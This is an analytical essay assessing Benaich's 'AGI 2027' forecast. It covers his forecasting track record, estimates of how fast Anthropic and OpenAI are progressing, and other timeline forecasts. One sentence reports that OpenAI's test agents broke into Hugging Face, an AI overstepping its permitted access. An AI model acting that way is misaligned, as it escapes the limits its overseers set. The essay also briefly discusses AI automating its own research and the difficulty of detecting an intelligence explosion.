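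The accuracy page also contains older figures from July 2026, before Benaich graded the 2025 forecasts. At that point, 59 forecasts had been graded, with a strict rate of 53% and a half-credit rate of 59%, so it matters which set a quoted number comes from. The ten new grades lowered the strict rate by about five points but the half-credit rate by only two, because five of the ten were partial hits.

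The 2025 edition has the lowest strict rate. Opinions differed at the time on how hard its forecasts were. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), a review in the newsletter The Batch, described most of them as predictable. The blog post *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) called them aggressive and reported that GPT-5 Pro, then a leading OpenAI model, gave an expected total of only 3.1 correct forecasts out of ten. Two came true, so the low rate may be due more to difficult forecasts than to a decline in Benaich's judgment.

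In the three graded editions since Hogarth left, Benaich has had 12 hits out of 30, or 40%. When they wrote the report together, they had 21 out of 39, or 54%. Samples this small could easily produce such a gap by chance.

### The rules and four examples

Benaich publishes a one-line reason with each grade. He gives a partial hit to a forecast that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event happened on a smaller scale than predicted or a different company was responsible. He promises never to revise a grade quietly, and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits because he does the grading himself.

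"AGI 2027" doesn't fit these rules well. It has no threshold, so nobody can say that AI came close but fell short. Benaich also normally grades in October, before the forecast year is over. He likewise graded the data center forecast before the November 2026 elections.

A forecast about shopping shows how much a precise threshold helps. In 2025, Benaich predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from "agentic checkout" and that spending on advertising aimed at AI agents would reach $5 billion. In the State of AI Report essay *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*, written before the grading, he explained that an agent had to complete the purchase itself. This ruled out using the software company Salesforce's estimate that about 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025 were linked to AI, because it included every purchase that AI had influenced.

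Neither condition was met on the evidence Benaich found, so he recorded a miss. The market also developed more slowly than expected, and EMARKETER's *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT* (2026) cut its forecast of the year's sales through AI platforms by about 4%, to $19.74 billion, partly because shoppers had little interest in letting an agent buy things for them. In *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) used the missed forecast to explain why he keeps every condition, because doing so makes grading "a test of the actual claim rather than a looser thematic match".

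He was less strict with a forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis. Before grading it, he wrote in the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". The lab had to lead in broad ability and keep that lead through routine leaderboard updates.

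In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took first place on the web development leaderboard run by Arena (formerly LMArena). According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), it passed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in these tests. But both models were still ahead of it on Artificial Analysis's broader index (Counterpoint Research, 2026).

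Benaich recorded a full hit, though he conceded on the State of AI Report scorecard that Kimi led on one task leaderboard and did not have overall or sustained supremacy. The forecast's wording required only "a major leaderboard", which makes the grade defensible, although it is hard to defend by the standard in his essay. That standard was not part of the forecast, and he didn't apply it. The definition of AGI on his 2025 slide isn't part of "AGI 2027" either, so he could grade that forecast without applying the definition.

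The 2018 forecast about deep learning had no threshold, and Benaich and Hogarth found it hard to evaluate. They graded it a partial hit, although their explanation begins with "Yes" and the forecast hadn't failed any condition. Their system has no grade for a forecast that cannot be judged, so they used the partial hit instead. "AGI 2027" could plausibly be graded the same way.

The fourth example is the one most closely related to AGI. In 2023, Benaich predicted that self-improving AI agents would "crush" the best existing results in a complex environment, such as a big-budget video game or scientific work. He didn't say what margin would count as crushing them. A year later he marked the forecast as a miss, commenting "Not yet, despite promising work on open-endedness". Open-endedness is the study of AI systems that keep finding new things to learn. To his credit, he didn't count the promising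 work as a partial hit.

### Lenient and harsh grades

Other ambitious forecasts were graded more leniently. In 2021, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that AI agents using transformers, the design behind today's language models, would surpass human performance in large and rich game environments. They counted this as a hit because two systems had made "progress in this direction". By that standard, they could count "AGI 2027" as a hit even if no AI had matched people.

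Another 2021 forecast was that a small image-recognition model would match the leading model's 90.88% accuracy with a tenth of its parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The State of AI Report counted this as correct, but the model it cited as proof reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, so it met neither condition.

Benaich has made at least one exception to his rule against editing forecasts. In 2023 he predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The 2024 slides broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", and he graded the broader version a hit. A note on the scorecard explains the change, but a reader who looks only at the total won't see it.

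The other hit from the 2025 edition is also debatable. Benaich predicted that a major AI lab would return to releasing frontier models openly to win over the US administration. His evidence is releases by NVIDIA and the smaller company Poolside, and a commitment from another company, Reflection. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* had said in advance that at most five labs should count as major, and that Elon Musk's xAI was the only realistic candidate.

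Benaich also graded some of his forecasts harshly. In 2024, he predicted that Apple's research would speed up the spread of personal AI that runs on people's own devices. Such AI did spread, but not because of Apple's research. In the State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple*, he describes the mistake as the right trend with the wrong protagonist. His own rules list that as a reason for a partial hit, but he recorded a miss.

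Outside readers have generally found Benaich a strict grader. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted in the blog post, thought Benaich could have claimed seven or eight hits out of ten for the 2024 forecasts instead of five. The post's author called the grading "tough but fair" and trusted it enough to let Benaich's grades settle a set of prediction markets, where people bet on whether a forecast will come true.

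The same post lists two of the 2024 forecasts, on foreign state investment and on the EU's AI Act, as failures. The scorecard now has both as partial hits. The post may have simplified the original grades, or Benaich may have raised them later. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) gives only the score of 5 out of 10, which fits either explanation. Counting both as misses would lower the half-credit rate only from 57% to 56%. TIME (2023) reported that five of the nine forecasts in the 2022 edition were correct, the same number as on the scorecard today.

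A stricter grader might count five of the hits as partial: the two from 2021, the chip forecast and both from 2025. That would lower the strict rate to 28 out of 69, or 41%. A grader who agreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh's upper figure for 2024 would instead add three hits and get 52%. Reasonable people could score the same record about eleven points apart, even though most of the forecasts were far more specific than "AGI 2027".

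### Forecasts that came true late

Benaich attributes his misses to "timing, more than direction". His example is a 2018 forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. He and Hogarth marked it as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. His 2023 forecast that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model also came true too late to count.

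Benaich and Hogarth also predicted in 2021 that Anthropic would publish work important enough to make it a third pole of AGI research. A year later, they graded this "Not yet" on their scorecard. In 2026, Benaich named Anthropic as one of the three companies at the frontier.

Timing doesn't explain every miss. Benaich predicted in 2024 that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it roughly doubled to $3 billion. He accepts in the State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* that he was wrong about what investors would do. The Apple forecast named the wrong company. In an Air Street Press review of the report's first five years, Benaich wrote that a wave of takeovers among AI chip start-ups, first predicted in 2021, "has not happened … yet".

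The word "yet" appears in the stated reasons for 8 of the 23 misses. Describing a failed forecast this way is generous, because any event that hasn't happened can be called late. Benaich hasn't published a count of how many misses later came true and how long they took, which he would need to show that timing is the main problem.

If his diagnosis is right, it counts against "AGI 2027" in particular, because that forecast names a year as well as an event. Many people who doubt the year still expect AGI eventually. If AGI arrived in 2030, Benaich would be right about the direction, but the forecast would still be wrong. He accepts this on the accuracy page, where he writes that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

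But forecasters can also expect too little of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined one-year forecasts by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Even this optimistic group's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a cybersecurity test was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. Their forecasts for a mathematics test and a machine-learning research test were almost exactly right. Benaich tends to predict things too early, which is a reason to be careful with his dates, but it doesn't prove that AI will progress more slowly than he expects.

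### The hit rate is not the chance of AGI

Of Benaich's 69 forecasts, 48% have come true. This doesn't establish that "AGI 2027" has a 48% chance of coming true, partly because the sample is small. A forecaster with the same ability could have had several more or fewer hits through luck.

A 95% confidence interval shows how much luck might have affected the hit rate. If every forecast had the same chance of success and the results were independent, the standard error of the hit rate would be √(0.478 × 0.522 ÷ 69), or about 0.06. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from 36% to 60%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives 36% to 59%. Under the same assumptions, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

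These assumptions hold only roughly. Forecasts from the same year can fail together, for instance when a whole market grows more slowly than expected. Some forecasts were also much easier to get right than others. In 2019, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. The interval is also calculated as if the grades were correct, so it doesn't account for disagreements about how lenient the grading was.

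The larger problem is that AGI is a different kind of event from those on the scorecard. Most of the earlier forecasts concerned a single deal, product, law or test score. Benaich labels "AGI 2027" as research, a category with a half-credit rate of 63% in July 2026 and about 64% once the two research forecasts from 2025 are added. But the hits in that category include an AI-written paper accepted at a conference workshop and an open model that beat OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. AGI would require AI to do such things and much more, across nearly all mental work, so the category's success rate isn't the probability that the AGI forecast is right.

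A hit rate also depends on which forecasts a person chooses to make. Benaich could raise his to 90% by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. Without a probability for each forecast, nobody can check whether the events he considered more likely happened more often.

His record can still be a reason to adjust an existing estimate. Suppose Benaich is twice as likely to publish "AGI 2027" if AGI will arrive that year as he is if it won't. A reader who previously saw a 5% chance should raise it to about 10%, and one who saw a 60% chance should raise it to 75%. Almost all of the difference between them comes from what they believed beforehand. The factor of two is a guess, because the scorecard has no earlier AGI forecasts from which to estimate it.

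Epoch AI's results suggest that even an excellent short-term forecasting record would be weak evidence of accuracy about the date of AGI. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted AI test scores about as well as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much those scores indicate about AI's ability to do the rest of human work.

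## Whether the evidence points to AGI by the end of 2027

Benaich says he expects AGI in 2027 because of the speed of progress. His launch essay gives plenty of evidence that progress is fast, and stronger results came out in the two months after it.

### The evidence in the report

One figure in the essay concerns how soon AI might build better AI. Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its model research is led by its own AI, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the index is meant to let the public see to what extent AI is building the next version of itself. The company publishes it alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how it allocates computing power.

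Benaich reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude carried out the research, while researchers still set the tasks and supervised the work. The figure doesn't mean that research went 26% faster, because researchers may hand over the easiest tasks first.

Benaich next points to benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a maximum score. He writes that AI systems came close to the maximum within months on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks that their designers expected to challenge AI for years. This shows that AI improved faster than the designers expected. But once several systems score close to 100%, the test can no longer measure how far any of them has to go. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving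 rapidly*, explain that METR had this problem with its own tests of publicly available models. They found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

Open mathematical problems avoid the ceiling because nobody knows the answers in advance. Epoch AI keeps a collection of problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. By the time of Benaich's essay, it listed nine solutions, four by AI alone and five by people and AI together. Benaich doesn't say how many problems it contains, so the nine solutions show that AI can do such work but not how reliably.

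### Results since October

METR made the most detailed outside study of the pace of progress. Its staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

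The score grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR estimated about twice the earlier pace for well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate was for well-specified tasks.

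Readers can't check all of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so not all of it is proof of faster progress.

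OpenAI's data came out on 22 November and concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and its loss is low when the one that actually comes next was given a high probability. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has. OpenAI tested 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

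In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for METR. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%.

However, a model's ability depends on more than how well it predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

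The reverse may have happened in 2026, when loss fell sharply but two capability indexes showed no matching change. METR researchers suggested a reason on 5 December, which the Swedish news site Techkoll covered in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain why the measures disagree. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual research. Until someone tests it, a sevenfold change in loss is poor evidence of a sevenfold change in anything people would use to recognize AGI.

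The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude got far ahead near the end, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

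Few people expected AI to do this so soon, and it shows that AI can do more than repeat known results. But it is weaker evidence for AGI than its fame suggests, because mathematics was already one of AI's strongest subjects. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics on the ten-ability test from Hendrycks's group in 2025, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not raise its total score.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in a paper of the same name. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and a project counts as a success only if the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. According to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, that model reached 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's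 GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence for "AGI 2027", since the standard is professional work and the projects come from a real market. But the best model still failed on almost 59% of the projects, so there is a lot left to do.

### From fast progress to a date

The argument for AGI by the end of 2027 is roughly that AI is improving at about twice its earlier pace, so the almost fifteen months between Benaich's forecast and the end of 2027 would bring as much progress as about two and a half years did before. On this argument, that would be enough for AI to catch up with people at the tasks it still does badly, especially if AI speeds up its own development further.

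Even the first part of this calculation varies widely across METR's range. Fifteen months at 1.3 times the earlier pace are equivalent to about a year and seven months at that earlier pace, while fifteen months at 3 times are equivalent to almost four years.

Another way to reach a date is to extend the trends, as the table does for two of the measures, using only the first and last figures given above. The straight line adds the same number of percentage points every month. The S-curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches 100%. For the Anthropic index, the calculation treats "under 1%" as 1%.

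| Measure | Latest figure | December 2027, straight line | December 2027, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's measured research led by Claude | 26% (August 2026) | 93% | Over 99% |
| Share of Remote Labor Index projects done to a professional standard | 41% (November 2026) | 80% | 95% |

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, got a similar result from Anthropic's data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of the year. ("RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement.)

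A curve through only two points, like those in the table, doesn't deserve much weight. Still, a forecast of AGI in 2027 doesn't require a sudden leap, because continued progress at the recent rate would take AI a long way on both measures.

AGI by the end of 2027 would require three more things. The pace of progress has to hold until then. The gains have to spread from tasks AI does well to tasks it does badly. And either AI has to automate AI research early enough to help, or AGI has to be achievable without that.

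### Whether the pace will hold

Evidence of faster progress predates METR's visit to Anthropic. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

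METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suspects a more ordinary cause. In a reply to METR on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts running since that year, the blogger points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The usual explanation for that speedup is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models had no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later.

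If nostalgebraist is right, each company sped up once, and there is less reason to expect the pace to double again. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account fairly well, although METR also offers other explanations for the gap. But even a one-time increase leaves Anthropic moving at about twice its old speed, and the simplest version of the argument for 2027 requires no further speedup.

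OpenAI's loss data may have an equally ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research at once in March 2026, with a lot of unused computing power available. The timing matches the bend in METR's chart. If gw is right, the steep fall in loss is partly OpenAI catching up, and it should slow down once that is done. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, only that METR should have included it as the default explanation.

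A panel of AI experts has doubts about scaling, which means building AI with ever more data and computing power. The panel of twelve, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, wrote the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that publishes a report every five years. The report came out on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel believes that scaling produced the main advances since 2021, but that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models costs too much.

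This would be a serious problem for "AGI 2027" if recent progress had come mainly from larger training runs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer. He added that people tend to overestimate the computing power involved. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his remarks in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

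The AI100 panel expects the next phase of progress to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, which is close to what METR and McCandlish describe. It warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". The panel's argument is a better reason to doubt that larger data centers will produce AGI than to doubt that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027.

The most recent data show no sign of a slowdown. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which included three unreleased models. The one from November has a much lower loss than earlier models and, as 机器之心 notes, a capability score well above that of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis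 of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked or what it ruled out.

Companies could also choose to slow down. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September. Pachocki later proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and stay below each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for slower gains. OpenAI has paused some frontier reinforcement learning once, after its test agents broke into Hugging Face. A forecast based on technical trends leaves out such decisions, so an agreement to slow down in 2027 could make "AGI 2027" wrong even if the trends were right.

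### Whether the gains will spread to weak areas

Most of the evidence of rapid progress comes from tasks with clear answers. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can give a model millions of problems and reward correct solutions. This is harder for tasks like advising a client or judging a colleague's plan. METR limits its main finding to well-specified tasks for this reason, and is uncertain how far the finding applies to real work.

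Progress also isn't always steady. Benaich finds that frontier models' strengths can change from one generation to the next. In his experience, Anthropic's Opus 5 was a step back from Opus 4.6, and Opus 5.5 was good again. This is one user's opinion, but it suggests that a model with a higher average score may not be better at everything.

The Remote Labor Index is the strongest evidence that AI progress extends beyond mathematics and code. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, which would be hard to achieve if AI were improving only in those two areas. A project fails if it falls short of professional quality in any important way, so some of the 59% that failed may be near misses that a slightly better model would get right. Others may need an ability that current models lack altogether. The total score doesn't separate the two, and the date of AGI depends a lot on which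 kind is more common.

Freelance projects are also easier for AI than many jobs, because someone has already described what the client wants and the work ends with delivery. An employee has to find out what needs doing, remember what went wrong last month and improve at the job. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on the ten-ability test. In his forecast about continual learning, Benaich treats this ability as one still to be achieved in the coming year.

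He replies that better tools can make up for some weaknesses. In a controlled coding study that he describes, researchers left the weights of an older Chinese model, GLM-5.1, unchanged but gave it different tools, context and feedback. Its success rate on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. Similar changes could help an agent keep track of a long job. But people designed the improvements in this study, whereas an employee who learns on the job improves without anyone redesigning their tools, context or feedback.

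AI is further behind in physical work. Benaich thinks robotics is approaching its "GPT-2 moment", referring to a 2019 language model that was promising but far from reliable. His best example is a system from the robotics company Skild, which had 100,000 hours of pretraining and performed unfamiliar tasks after watching video demonstrations. It scored 66% on the company's measure of completed steps, against 9% for a comparable system given instructions in words. A robot that completes two-thirds of the steps in a task will often fail the task. These limitations matter little if AGI is defined to cover only mental work, but they would probably rule out AGI in 2027 under a definition that includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

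The AI100 panel's other reason for doubt is that it finds no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and it concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way". If AI were close to matching people at most paid work, those figures might show some sign of it. But companies take time to reorganize, and the best models in November 2026 were much better at freelance work than those of a year earlier. There are also signs of demand. Benaich puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by late summer, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year. Weak returns so far are better evidence of how companies used the AI of 2025 than of what AI will be able to do at the end of 2027.

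### Whether AI has to automate its own research

AI already does a lot of the work in AI labs. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an AI "research intern", which can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for a full "automated AI researcher" is March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. That is three months after the end of 2027, so OpenAI's schedule doesn't require a fully automated researcher within the forecast year.

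METR similarly found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, earlier than the company thought.

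Automating one part of research may also speed up the whole project by much less than it speeds up that part. Suppose coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.5625 of the original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where Claude now writes so much code that human review has become the constraint.

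The factor of eight is Anthropic's own figure for how much more code its contributors merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) put it into several standard economic models and found that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output in all of them. Unlike the simple calculation above, the models account for people shifting their effort toward work that AI speeds up. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some METR colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

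Timing is a bigger difficulty. On Todd's extrapolation, AI would be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, which would leave no time for the automated researchers to produce AGI before the deadline. For full automation to lead to AGI in 2027, it would have to arrive by about the middle of the year. Otherwise, AGI would have to come from people and AI working together, as they do now, at something like the current pace.

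That is possible if the remaining gap is small. Researchers might find a good method for learning on the job in 2027, just as they found out how to train reasoning models in 2024, and this could remove several weaknesses at once. Nobody can forecast such a discovery from a trend line. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar conclusion about automated research. It says that the existing evidence is not enough to forecast how automated research will develop, and warns that it may be difficult to detect an "intelligence explosion" in advance or to rule one out.

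The evidence makes AGI by the end of 2027 a realistic possibility, and considerably more likely than when Benaich published the forecast. How likely depends mostly on the definition. AI that matches the median person at most mental tasks would need only modest further progress, and some people would argue that it already exists. To match the full range of human ability at every kind of paid mental work, the standard on Benaich's 2025 slide, AI would have to succeed at nearly all the freelance projects it now fails and also learn on the job. Current trends could take AI most of the way to meeting the freelance requirement by December 2027, but there is no comparable trend to extend for learning on the job.

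## How the date compares with other forecasts made in 2026

Other forecasts made in 2026 for AGI, or something like it, range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Several of them changed by a year or more between spring and autumn, so knowing the month a forecast was made is almost as important as knowing who made it.

Forecasts can also differ because they date different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may have in mind when they discuss AI timelines, including the creation of a system with particular abilities, its first effects on the physical world, and the point at which AI has taken over AI research. Someone could consistently expect the system to be created in 2027 and to first affect the physical world in 2035.

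### The LEAP panel and Metaculus

LEAP, the panel whose median for AGI is 2050, surveys experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks) and 58 superforecasters. Fewer than a quarter of the experts were computer scientists, so "AI experts" is a slightly misleading name for them, although economists may be better able than computer scientists to judge what AI can do in other occupations.

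The AGI question was in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It used the test already mentioned, in which AI outperforms the top 10% of professionals on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the full definition, which also requires that AI reach this level in every mainly non-physical occupation, that the system be commercially available, and that it be compared with human performance in 2025.

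The word "every" makes the definition very demanding. AI that outperformed nearly all accountants, programmers and translators would still not meet it if it did badly at the work of judges. A system that a lab kept for its own use would not meet it either, because nobody could buy it. In one respect the definition is easier to meet than the one on Benaich's 2025 slide, since AI may fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. A footnote to the institute's post describes the event more loosely, as AI outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

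The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, rather than forecasting AGI directly. Members first gave the probability that this would happen before 2100, then the year they expected it to happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

The 2050 median is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the overall median is later. For an expert who sees a 20% chance of no AGI this century, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% mark in 2050 and the 75% mark in 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of different answers. The same calculation gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the typical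 expert on the panel must have thought AGI by the end of 2027 quite unlikely.

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, had much earlier dates. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), Metaculus forecasters in February expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033. The first requires a single system to pass a fairly easy test of imitating a person in conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The second requires a harder conversation test, broad expert knowledge, good programming and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

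Both events differ from the AGI on Benaich's slide. A system could meet the first set of requirements and still be useless in most offices. The second set includes a model car requirement, which could delay that event until years after AI had mastered every desk job. The five-year gap between the dates shows how much the choice of event matters, even on one website.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has revised its dates more often than any of these panels. In a note added to the scenario that November, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for AGI when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later.

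A forecaster may consider 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still think it will probably come later. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the project gave superhuman coders a roughly 25% chance of arriving in 2027, which is high for one year but far from a confident prediction.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2027 for AGI when the writing began. Eli Lifland, another author, confirms in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to that median. But by publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The project wrote that post after several newspapers reported a long delay by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had become later, but by less than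 the newspapers suggested.

#### The method based on task length

The AI Futures Project's first forecasts of 2026 were about when an automated coder would arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

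Both relied mainly on METR's measurements of task length. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. To get a date, a forecaster needs the current horizon, the time it takes to double, and the horizon an automated coder would need.

Kokotajlo used a doubling time of four months and required a horizon of one year of human work. LEAP's survey gives 1.5 hours as the best result on 20 April. A working year is about 2,000 hours, roughly 1,300 times as long, so the horizon would have to double a little over ten times. At four months per doubling, that would take about three and a half years, until late 2029. In the project's full model, progress can also speed up as AI takes over more of the research, which helps explain why Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier.

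Small changes to these numbers have large effects. Kokotajlo had previously used a doubling time of 5.5 months, and in the simple calculation the shorter figure alone brings the date forward by more than a year. He also lowered the required horizon from three years to one. This was a reasonable judgment, not a measurement, based on how much Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project admits that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the doublings will speed up.

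#### New methods in August

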